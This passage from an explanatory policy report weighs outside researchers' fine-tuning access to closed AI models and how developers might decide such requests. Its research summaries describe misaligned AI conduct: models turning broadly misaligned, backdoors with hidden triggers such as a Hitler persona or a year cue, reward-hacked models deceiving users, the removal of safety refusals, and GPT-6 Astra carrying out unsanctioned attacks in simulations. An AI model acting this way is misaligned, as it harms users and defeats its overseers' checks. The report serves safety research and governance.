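Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the agreement. OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" data in its announcement, and both terms can be read narrowly. A fine-tuning team can avoid this kind of dispute by specifying the model, the number of jobs and the permitted data in the contract.

### The dismissed researchers

Secrets can also leave a company through its staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, deny wrongdoing.

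Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Wang got a different explanation, that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never completed her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three deny any foul play in dealing with METR and deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

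OpenAI said in a public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation found the fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. The public evidence is too limited to show that anyone passed on a trade secret.

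A company has a legal reason to police what its staff tell outsiders, because a court may ask whether it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. But employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably say as little as possible. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI signed METR up again six weeks later, so the first fear has not come true, but Apollo's complaint gives some support to the second.

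A fine-tuning project depends much less on such conversations, because the team can usually do its work without hearing how the developer trained the original model. But when a job fails for no obvious reason, someone has to explain why, so the agreement should name a contact and list the subjects that person may discuss.

### How far the precedent goes

OpenAI has agreed to show outsiders source code, training data and unfinished models, which reveal far more about its methods than a fine-tuning interface does, so it can't convincingly argue that trade secrets rule out hosted fine-tuning in general. It would have to name something the interface exposes that contracts, filters or rounding numerical outputs can't protect.

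The precedent is weaker support for a larger programme. OpenAI chose four organisations, and it will screen Transluce's staff before they work on site, using devices it provides. Fifty university teams of four would mean vetting 200 people, and every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. But these teams wouldn't need to see the source code or work in OpenAI's offices. If the adapters and training records stay on the server, a dishonest member could pass on only the model's answers and whatever the team had inferred from them, which is little more than a paying customer could collect.

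A developer has a stronger case for refusing when a team asks for more than access to the interface. Someone studying why a model resists a certain kind of training may need the original safety data or a long discussion with the people who made it. This is similar to the access the embedded assessors get, and a developer can reasonably insist on similar vetting, on-site work and redaction. The same holds for an unreleased model, because its existence and abilities may be secret until launch.

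## What the blocked research is worth

Turning down a research request has a downside too, because nobody learns what the study would have found. Researchers who ask to fine-tune a model usually want to know how training changes its character, what it knows about itself, whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, or whether its safety training survives further training. Researchers have already made findings on all four questions through OpenAI's commercial service. How much is lost when a request is refused depends largely on whether researchers could have found the same answer using an open-weight model.

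### How training changes a model's character

Training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example, but harmless data can have this effect too. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. The tuned model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and put the number of US states at 38.

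Their explanation compares two lessons the model could have drawn from the data *D*. It could have learned to act as if it were the 19th century in general (*C*), or to do so only when the subject is birds (*B*):

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(B)} \approx \frac{P(C)}{P(B)}$$

Both lessons fit the training answers equally well, so the outcome depends on which one was more likely to the model before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who turn Victorian only when someone mentions a bird, so *C* was much more likely from the start. The researchers call this explanation speculation. It accounts for the result after the fact but doesn't predict the effect of the next dataset.

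Fictional characters in training data can also change how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking advice turns rude and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. Another AI model then played a user asking for help with matters such as cooking, money and home safety. When this user was insulting, the tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for models trained only on harmless stories. In one conversation, it gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message. The tuned model never gave harmful advice to a polite user.

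The model also picked up more from characters who resembled it. When the stories gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters another, the tuned model mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. It was more influenced by characters from elite universities than by otherwise identical characters from less famous ones. Developers are considering adding invented stories to their training data to improve a model's behaviour, so they can use the finding that the effect depends on who the characters are as well as what they do.

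Ordinary customers could cause such changes without noticing. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained a model on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers, and its views shifted in the same direction on subjects far from economics. They found similar effects with data meant to resemble what real customers upload, such as answers to personnel questions.

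### What a model knows about itself

Auditing would be easier if a model could accurately describe its own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether GPT-4o could learn to do this. The researchers recorded how the model answered many prompts, then trained it on 30,000 questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its answer would be. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, it did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so a researcher who could only send prompts would have seen little sign of self-knowledge.

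An accuracy of 49.4% is too low for an auditor to rely on, and some questions, such as what the third word of an answer would be, remained hard. The gain could also come from learning general patterns rather than from introspection, though the paper concludes from further experiments that introspection contributes.

Models can also be aware of habits they have only just acquired. Betley, Tan and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment* that their discovery grew out of an earlier project, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), on whether models are aware of behaviour they have learned. When the team asked the insecure-code model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

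### Whether hidden abilities can be drawn out

A developer that removes dangerous facts from its training data hopes the model can't work them out from what is left. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can make such inferences, using harmless facts. Through OpenAI's service, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance or direction between known cities and five others identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time.

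In other tasks, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write out its definition, and models trained on single coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked less well than training, and failed almost completely on the cities task. These results are among the few that show how much more a model gains from training on material than from reading it. They matter for the Frontier Model Forum's warning that fine-tuning could restore knowledge a developer has removed. However, the comparison favours training, because the researchers chose tasks that would show its effect and didn't let the models reason step by step about the examples in the prompt.

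GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. They could make that comparison because OpenAI gave them GPT-4 fine-tuning access and computing credits through its Researcher Access Program. Even so, they judged that models of that time were unlikely to reconstruct anything as complicated as a real hazard.

Fine-tuning doesn't always bring out an ability, and it can be hard to tell why it failed. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) describes a way to train models to paraphrase a text over ten rounds until AI-detection software classifies it as human-written. The method worked on open-weight Llama and Qwen models. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 nano on the same data through OpenAI's service, it paraphrased coherently, but its output didn't evade the detectors to a useful degree. The researchers suspect that OpenAI mixes extra data or procedures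 into customers' training, but they can't check. The cause could equally be the model itself, since they tried only one OpenAI model.

### Whether safety training survives

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Betley, Cocola and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of them is harmful or identifies Hitler on its own, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them into a dataset in which 97% of the examples showed good behaviour. The model trained on this dataset behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that formatting.

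Betley, Cocola and colleagues also created a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the training data. They trained the model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot. A provider that checks each example separately would have trouble finding anything wrong with this data, though the researchers didn't test any filters.

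Researchers also use fine-tuning to look for defences. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested defences on GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, training each model in two stages. The researchers included GPT-4.1 because such defences matter most in commercial services.

### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers about how access shapes their work. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decides whether a project happens. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning and expected to drop the project without a practical way to fine-tune them. Open models weren't a solution because the largest were too expensive and complicated to tune.

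Eight interviewees complained that developers also disclose too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training. A fine-tuning programme could lead to more mistakes like that if it doesn't disclose what training the starting model has had or what its own training method does.

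Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 safety papers published from 2020 to April 2023. Nearly three quarters of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people want) involved fine-tuning. None of the 19 used an API. Eleven used a model built by the researchers or their organisation, and the other eight used open models. The sample leans towards insiders because Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. It also predates GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, so the absence of APIs partly reflects what developers offered at the time.

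Many evaluators don't need fine-tuning and can work with much less access. Interviewees who worked on evaluations said they could still learn plenty by prompting models, though some wanted fine-tuning to reveal abilities that a model doesn't otherwise show. Some outside safety research can therefore continue when a developer refuses fine-tuning, and applicants for fine-tuning access should explain why prompting wouldn't be enough.

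Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that offers at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible training for trusted people who can show a need. They also ask developers to disclose the training method, provide related models of different sizes, and keep old models available so that others can repeat the work. OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-4.1 in January 2027 goes against the last request. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the bird-name experiment on OpenAI's own service.

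### How often papers retrain closed models

The best count of how researchers use open and closed models comes from Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models, favouring the most cited, and kept the 258 that needed the weights. Of these, 174 (67%) fine-tuned a model. For comparison, they found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which prompted the model without fine-tuning it. In a separate search for papers that tuned closed models, they found eight, all using OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

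Miller and colleagues selected their 174 open-model papers and eight closed-model papers in different ways. They kept an open-model paper only if it needed the weights, and they found the closed-model papers by looking specifically for fine-tuning. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that 96% of papers that retrain models (174 of 182) use open weights.

The absence of fine-tuning among the 129 papers is also weak evidence about demand. The sample ends in 2024, and fine-tuning for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku became available only in the second half of that year, so most of these researchers had no such service.

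Their comparison of each open-model paper with what OpenAI's service allowed is more informative. Most of the fine-tuning could not have run there, because it used a technique OpenAI didn't offer, settings customers couldn't change or too much data. (During the study, OpenAI halved the limit on a training file to 512 MB.) For example, researchers from the University of Virginia and Princeton needed the weights of two open models to try a simpler reward they had devised for training models on human preferences. A research programme that lifted the data filters but kept the standard training methods would therefore leave much of this work on open-weight models.

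### Can open-weight models replace closed ones?

A developer can reply that researchers should use models they can download. That is a good answer for many questions, since most of the findings above also hold on open-weight models. The "reversal curse", which Miller and colleagues give as an example of research through an API, also holds on them. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A, and about 3,600 invented examples were enough to show this in both GPT-3 and Llama-1.

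| Finding | Closed model | Open-weight model | Result on the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after an insult | GPT-4.1 | Kimi-K2.6 | Same pattern, but some harmful advice even before training |
| Broad change from narrow, harmless data | GPT-4.1 | Several | Same effect in the experiments chosen for repetition |
| Working out unstated facts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Similar on the one task repeated |
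| Predicting its own answers | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | Similar |
| Reversal curse | GPT-3 | Llama-1 | Same failure |
| Paraphrasing past AI detectors | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama and Qwen | Worked, though it had failed on the closed model |

The table probably makes open-weight models look like better substitutes than they are, because researchers choose which experiments to repeat and may not report failures. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 open-weight models, it appeared consistently in only two. A team that tried only the other ten might have concluded that the effect barely existed.

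Open-weight models also allow experiments that no commercial service does. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how a trained-in trait, such as flattery, spreads to subjects outside the training data. With full fine-tuning, the researchers found a regular relationship across model families. If *p*ᵢₙ is the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject, *p*ₒᵤₜ is the share on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then roughly:

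$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, for example, a trait that appears in half the answers on the training subject would appear in about 16% of answers on the other subject, and one that appears in 84% would appear in about half. This is a step towards predicting such spread in advance, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues had thought might be difficult. But unless *a* and *b* are the same for every model, someone would still have to fine-tune a closed model to find *a* and *b* for it.

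### How far open-weight models trail

The estimates cited earlier put open-weight models between several months and a year behind the best closed ones. Two narrower tests from 2026 suggest the gap depends heavily on the task. In *AgentFloor* (2026), published in May, an open-weight Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5, then about nine months old, to within an average of 0.4 percentage points on 30 tasks that mostly involved using tools. GPT-5 was better at long plans with lasting constraints, though neither model was reliable at them.

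*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tested models as assistants in a transit ticket kiosk. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 91.32 on the core tasks, against 90.63 and 90.00 for two versions of GPT-5.6. Both closed GPT models had higher overall scores and handled adversarial requests better. Neither test includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the current gap could be wider.

For most research, though, the relevant comparison is with closed models that outsiders could actually fine-tune. In June 2026 the largest frontier model on OpenAI's public service was still GPT-4.1, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. An open-weight model that keeps up with GPT-5 is very likely better than that. For general questions about how training works, the end of OpenAI's service therefore takes away little that researchers can't replace. (Google's newest Flash models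 may be stronger competition.)

Model size used to be the other obstacle. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model under a permissive licence, at 552 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights need about 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before training begins. Few university groups have that much hardware, but they can rent it. The *Story Imprinting* team trained Kimi-K2.6 through Tinker. Redwood Research expected Tinker to increase the number of safety papers that use reinforcement learning on big models.

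### Questions only a closed model can answer

Some questions are about a particular product. If a hospital wants to know whether further training would make GPT-6 Luna give dangerous advice, a result from Qwen is only a hint. The same goes for whether Gemini has memorised a certain novel, or whether a provider's auditor catches a planted backdoor. In the failed paraphrasing experiment, for example, the result on Llama and Qwen did not carry over to GPT-4.1 nano.

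Such differences may arise partly because each developer gives its assistant its own default character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the effects of training under a special instruction spread further when the character the model plays under that instruction is closer to its default. The researchers first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train a model to respond under the instruction as it normally would, and only then taught it bad habits. In all nine conditions, this first step made the habits spread further beyond the instruction. For reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task), the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 in one condition. If the default character matters this much, a finding about one company's assistant may not hold for another's.

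Other questions need a very capable model, whoever made it. An interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that there was little point in studying how a model keeps track of variables if the model could hardly do it. Open-weight models have since caught up on tasks like that, but frontier models have advanced too. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. That raised the question of whether training can remove the tendency, which researchers can't answer by studying a weaker model that seldom attempts such attacks.

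The requests that are hardest to replace also tend to be the riskiest. A study of how character changes in general can use an open-weight model with little loss. But there is no good substitute for studying what the newest model does once its safety training is gone, and that study would give outsiders access to exactly that model. Other research is hard to replace but carries little risk. For example, studying whether harmless data changes the political views of a commercially available model requires that specific model but no dangerous data. A developer that blocked this study would prevent hard-to-replace research to avoid a small risk.

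### The dispute of summer 2026

*Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) uses "model access gap" to mean the difference between what a developer's staff and outside safety researchers can do with the developer's models. In a post of 1 July 2026, *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo argued that this gap could become a serious problem, because AI may soon speed up research enormously and outsiders with older models would fall far behind. But the post ranks lack of fine-tuning last among five causes of the gap, after unreleased models, late releases, safeguards, and cost, in that order.

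Nardo expects outsiders to lose little productivity without fine-tuning. Developers will already have trained their internal models to do the work their own staff need, such as coding, and Nardo expects much of that skill to carry over to outsiders' work. If it doesn't, outsiders could write tests for the tasks they care about and ask developers to train on them.

A commenter agreed that access matters but distinguished using a model to speed up work from studying the model. The commenter considered fine-tuning and access to internals much more important for studying models, and thought access for that purpose mattered about as much as access for getting work done. Nardo later wrote in the same discussion that the post was mostly about using models. The two positions are therefore compatible, and a developer can't fairly cite the post as evidence that researchers don't need fine-tuning.

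The commenter is right about the research in question here. A team that plants a backdoor to test an auditor gains nothing from a model that is already good at coding, and the team can't replace the experiment with a test for the developer to train on. Nardo's forecast is also uncertain for ordinary use. Nardo hadn't seen complaints and so assumed that safeguards weren't yet hampering safety researchers, but another commenter replied that restrictions on hacking had recently been a huge problem for their team.

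Policy debate can also overlook people who study training entirely. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. A university group studying why narrow training changes a model's character fits none of these categories, so a programme designed around them could leave the group with no way to apply for access.

### Studies that never began

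A survey of published papers, such as CSET's, leaves out research that was never done. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described projects they had given up or never tried, and one said their laboratory had settled on other work to avoid the limits on access. Such choices also skew the survey's results, because researchers who plan around open-weight models produce papers that make those models seem to be all they need.

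Chance discoveries are even harder to value. Betley and colleagues say they discovered emergent misalignment by coincidence while studying self-knowledge. Nobody could have described the finding in an application, so a reviewer would have had to judge the request on the much less exciting question of self-knowledge. OpenAI then studied when and why the effect occurs, so it also benefited from what outsiders had found through its service.

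Most fine-tuning studies probably find nothing so surprising, and researchers who ask for access have a reason to exaggerate what they could do with it. A few exceptions to the usual restrictions give a rough idea of what such research can achieve. *Connecting the Dots* and *Covert Malicious Finetuning* both relied on special access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt says he got employee-level access at Anthropic without being an employee, and he thinks the arrangement could be a very good model for safety research. But developers choose who gets such access, so these projects may be more promising than the average application.

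A developer could document part of the loss by recording each request it turns down, the research question behind it, and whether the applicants later answered that question on another model. The record would still omit researchers who never apply because they expect a refusal.

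## How to decide on a request for access

A request for fine-tuning access combines a model, a kind of training, some data and a group of people. A developer that judges them all together will tend to refuse the request because of its riskiest part. In the procedure below, the developer judges each part separately. Applicants can also work through it before applying.

1. State the research question in one sentence, including what result would answer it.
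2. Find the least access that would answer it.
3. Rate each of the four concerns (leakage, an uncensored or misaligned model, publication, trade secrets) as low, medium or high.
4. Add safeguards for any concern rated medium or high.
5. Rate all four again.
6. Compare the remaining risk with the value of the study.
7. Decide, and set a date to review the decision.

The second step can shrink a request considerably, especially for evaluations, which often need only prompting. Bucknall and Trager found that studies of robustness (whether a model holds up under attack) need more access because they rely heavily on fine-tuning and also use gradients.

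Hurel and colleagues offer a usable scale for the ratings. A risk is high if the access is the main means of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. These definitions are already based on what the access adds, so raters are less likely to count a danger that exists anyway.

Hurel and colleagues also apply the scale themselves, in an Access–Risk Matrix that rates "write" access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind. They rate it high for the risks of manipulating the model, bypassing safeguards, using the model as a weapon and keeping access too long. They count fine-tuning as write access, so a developer could cite the matrix against any fine-tuning request. But write access also includes editing weights and safety controls directly. Its medium rating for theft is for someone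 taking the weights, which a researcher who trains through an interface never has. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say the ratings can change with context, so a developer should rate the specific request it received.

### The Access Assessment Matrix

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed that frontier companies publish Responsible Access Policies, which are procedures for deciding who gets what kind of access. They suggested presenting the results in an Access Assessment Matrix.

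The rows of the matrix are four groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are four kinds of access: a chat window, an interface for automated prompts, a fine-tuning API, and downloadable weights. The verdict for each of the 16 cells is that strong evidence indicates the access would be safe and highly beneficial, that more research is needed, or that the evidence suggests the harm might outweigh the benefits. The verdicts in the published example are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence for or against giving researchers fine-tuning access.

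By filling in the matrix, a company takes a position on each group before a particular request arrives. Kembery and Reed also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access, and to record what would change a decision. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest a trial period on a closely monitored interface. They advise the most caution about access that a company can't take back, such as downloaded weights.

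The matrix leaves much to judgement. A single column covers all fine-tuning, from a small adapter trained on filtered data to unfiltered training of a model without refusals. The matrix doesn't account for the model's age or strength, so a company would need a separate one for each model. Each verdict also combines risk and benefit, so two reviewers who agree about the risk can still choose different verdicts.

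Someone also has to decide who belongs in which row of the matrix. Kembery and Reed complained that OpenAI's safety framework of the time mentioned trusted parties without giving criteria for them, but they too let the companies define the term and decide how much evidence a verdict requires. That evidence was thin in 2024. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) wrote in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that the consequences of different kinds of access were not well understood, so many cells of the matrix would probably have had to read "more research needed".

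The matrix is better for deciding who may apply than which projects to approve, because two teams in the same row can ask to fine-tune the same model and pose very different risks.

### Matching safeguards to concerns

Each safeguard costs the researcher something and leaves at least one problem unsolved.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it costs the researcher | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
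| Tuning only on the provider's servers | Theft of the weights | No view of the model's internals; only the provider's training methods | Copying or misuse of the model's answers |
| An older or smaller model | Harm from an uncensored or misaligned model; loss of current secrets | The result may not hold for the newest model | Publication of a method that also works on newer models |
| Vetted people | Deliberate misuse | Delay; exclusion of people without an institution behind them | Accidents and stolen keys |
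| No internet access | Harmful actions by the model | No browsing, and no study of agents on real sites | Harmful text that a person copies out |
| Logging | Misuse and distillation that would otherwise go unnoticed | The developer can see test questions and planted triggers | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Deletion after the study | Later theft or misuse of the tuned model | Nobody can recheck the results on the same model | Answers that people have already saved |
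| Time-limited review before publication | Release of attack details and trade secrets | Delay, and some lost detail | Private use of what the team learned |

The last column matters most when rating a request the second time. Deleting a model doesn't make its answers harder to copy while the study is running, so a promise of deletion shouldn't lower the rating for distillation. A developer that applies all seven safeguards to every request will burden harmless projects for no benefit. A team asking a chatbot about its political views doesn't need the internet, so cutting off access has no effect.

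The developer can reduce some of the drawbacks. It can keep a tuned model on its servers for a year with all the access keys disabled, rather than deleting it at once, so that an independent researcher can check a disputed result. This brings back a small risk of theft, which is acceptable for a model trained to use Victorian bird names but perhaps not for one that no longer refuses harmful requests. To keep a hidden trigger secret, the developer can show the logs to its security staff but not to the auditors who will be tested.

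Giving researchers information about the model is also a safeguard. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model may fail to spot or reduce the risks they create if they know too little about the original. A short note on the model's safety training and which filters remain in place would help a team avoid accidents while revealing little to a competitor.

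Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of their risks, and many of these would also suit fine-tuning. Examples include a duty to report a dangerous ability to the developer within a set number of hours of finding it, and legal protection for good-faith research. However, their table has no controls for model manipulation, the risk they associate most directly with fine-tuning. The nearest item is sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list as a control against jailbreaks, so developers will have to devise other controls for model manipulation themselves.

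### What the EU code asks for outside evaluators

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out terms of access for outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but CSET says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

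Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate it, unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for evaluators and found none. That search could include a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, gradients, output scores, reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. By comparison, Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

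After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models as safe as one already assessed are also exempt from this requirement. The signatory must publish its criteria for judging applications. It may not train its models on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

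Neither access list includes fine-tuning. The code mentions it elsewhere, as one way to draw out a model's abilities during an evaluation, and requires tests to match what relevant attackers could do. If attackers could fine-tune the model, the tests presumably have to include fine-tuning, but the company's own staff can do that. An outside evaluator can cite this passage to argue for fine-tuning access, but it doesn't give them a right to it.

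The code also concerns evaluation, not research in general. It mentions supporting scientific study with academics and independent researchers only as an example of how a company might monitor a released model. A team that measures whether a model could help with a biological attack can apply as an evaluator, but the code gives no comparable claim to a team that studies why training on old bird names makes a model act Victorian.

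Researchers can still borrow the code's terms. They can reasonably propose a limit of thirty business days for publication review, and a developer that already accepts this limit for evaluators would need a reason to ask a university for longer. The code also bars companies from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. A research team that accepts logging can likewise permit storage and analysis for security checks only.

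### Vetted-user programmes in cybersecurity

Developers already relax safeguards for selected outsiders in one field, cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a programme that vets researchers and lets them use more permissive models for defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Google's Fairwind allowlist have a similar purpose.

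These programmes check who the user is and then lift restrictions in a single field, so a verified defender doesn't need new approval for every question about malware. A research fine-tuning programme could check people in the same way, but it should also approve each project because training a permissive model, unlike prompting it, makes a new model that nobody has tested.

The programmes cover only cybersecurity. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a commenter couldn't recall a similar programme that lifts restrictions on AI research. Another wrote that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on such research.

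In the same discussion, one commenter recalled that outsiders could once get keys to GPT-4's base model by sending a Slack message, though versions trained to comply with everything were harder to get. Such informal access favors people who know whom to message. It also encourages secrecy, because a group with special access may keep quiet so that others don't pester the developer for the same. A second commenter objected that developers can easily turn down such requests. Published criteria, like those the EU code requires for evaluators, would reduce the need for both contacts and secrecy.

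### Three requests worked through

The three requests below are invented, but they resemble research that people have done or proposed. The ratings are judgements, given first without safeguards and then with them.

| | Training on flawed code | Training with the team's own reward | Removing refusals to test biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Low → low | Medium → low | Medium → low |
| Uncensored or misaligned model | Medium → low | Medium → low | High → medium |
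| Publication | Low → low | Low → low | High → medium |
| Trade secrets | Low → low | Low → low | Low → low |
| Decision | Approve | Approve on a lighter model first | Refuse the training, offer supervised testing |

**Training on flawed code.** A university team wants to fine-tune a closed model on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping usually prevents misalignment in open-weight models, and the team wants to know whether the same is true of a closed one.

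The study needs supervised training without the data filter, and ten copies of the model saved during training. It doesn't need its own loss function, a model without refusals or any tools. An older model on general sale would be enough, but an open-weight model wouldn't, because the question is whether the earlier result carries over to closed models.

The team plans to ask each of the ten copies 48 questions 20 times, which gives 9,600 answers, far too few to interest anyone trying to distill the model. Publication would mainly help companies that fine-tune models honestly. Only the tuned model is rated a medium risk, because it will probably be misaligned and may also comply with harmful requests. Keeping it on the server without tools, leaving the biology filter on and deleting all ten copies afterwards would reduce that risk to low. The developer should also exempt only this training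 file from its data scan, not the team's whole account, by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file and rejecting any other file.

The developer should approve this request and review it after the first job or three months, whichever comes first. If the model behaves much worse than the plan predicted, the team should explain why before running more jobs.

**Training with the team's own reward.** A second team wants to reward a model for passing coding tests that it can cheat on, then check whether it deceives users in other work. OpenAI's researchers saw signs of this in their own models. The team needs ordinary coding tasks and its own reward function. Google's public preview already accepts both for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the team may not need special access if Google's rules allow the experiment.

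If the team wants a stronger model, reinforcement learning raises a problem that the first request didn't. With 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and ten passes, the model writes 160,000 answers, and the reward function has to score every one. If that function runs on the team's computers, all of those answers leave the developer's servers, about two fifths as many as the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi. The developer can avoid this by running the function on its own machines, in a sealed environment without network access, and giving the team the scores and a random sample of 5,000 answers. Debugging will then be slower, because the team will sometimes have to guess why the reward misfired.

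Scanning the data would help little here, because the tasks look innocent and any harmful aim would be in the reward. Someone has to read the reward code, and the grading instructions if another language model does the scoring. Williams and colleagues note that people who modify a model can raise its risk by weakening its safeguards or by improving its abilities, on purpose or by accident. Rewarding a model for cyberattacks that work would improve its abilities, and would deserve a much higher risk rating than rewarding it for passing faulty tests.

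The developer should approve a first stage on the lighter model and review the request when that stage ends. If no deception is found, the project shouldn't automatically end, because emergent misalignment also didn't appear in most of the smaller models researchers tried.

**Removing refusals to test biology.** A third team, of biosecurity specialists, wants to train away the refusals of a developer's newest model and measure how much the model would then help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer probably already has a version without refusals, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that further training would add comparatively little. The team can therefore answer its question by prompting that version instead of training its own.

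The answer would be different if the team wanted to know whether an attacker could add missing knowledge through training. In that case the developer could run the training itself, while the team designed the experiment and checked the results.

Even prompting is risky, because the biology filter has to be off. The developer should first compare its model's biology capabilities with those of the best fine-tuned open-weight model. If its model is no better, the risk drops to low and the team could work much more freely. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitments if at least one downloadable model is more capable.

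If the closed model is clearly better, two vetted members of the team could work in a room at the developer's offices. They would have a saved collection of scientific papers instead of the internet, because cutting off all reading material would understate what the model can do. They would take out only scores, and an independent expert would read the team's paper before publication. The risk stays at medium because people can remember what they have read.

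### A break-even calculation for the biology request

When a medium risk remains, a rough calculation can show what the decision depends on. Let *V* be the value of the answer to everyone, *s* the share of that value that would be lost without this access, *C* the developer's cost, *p* the added chance that the access leads to a serious attack, and *H* the damage from one:

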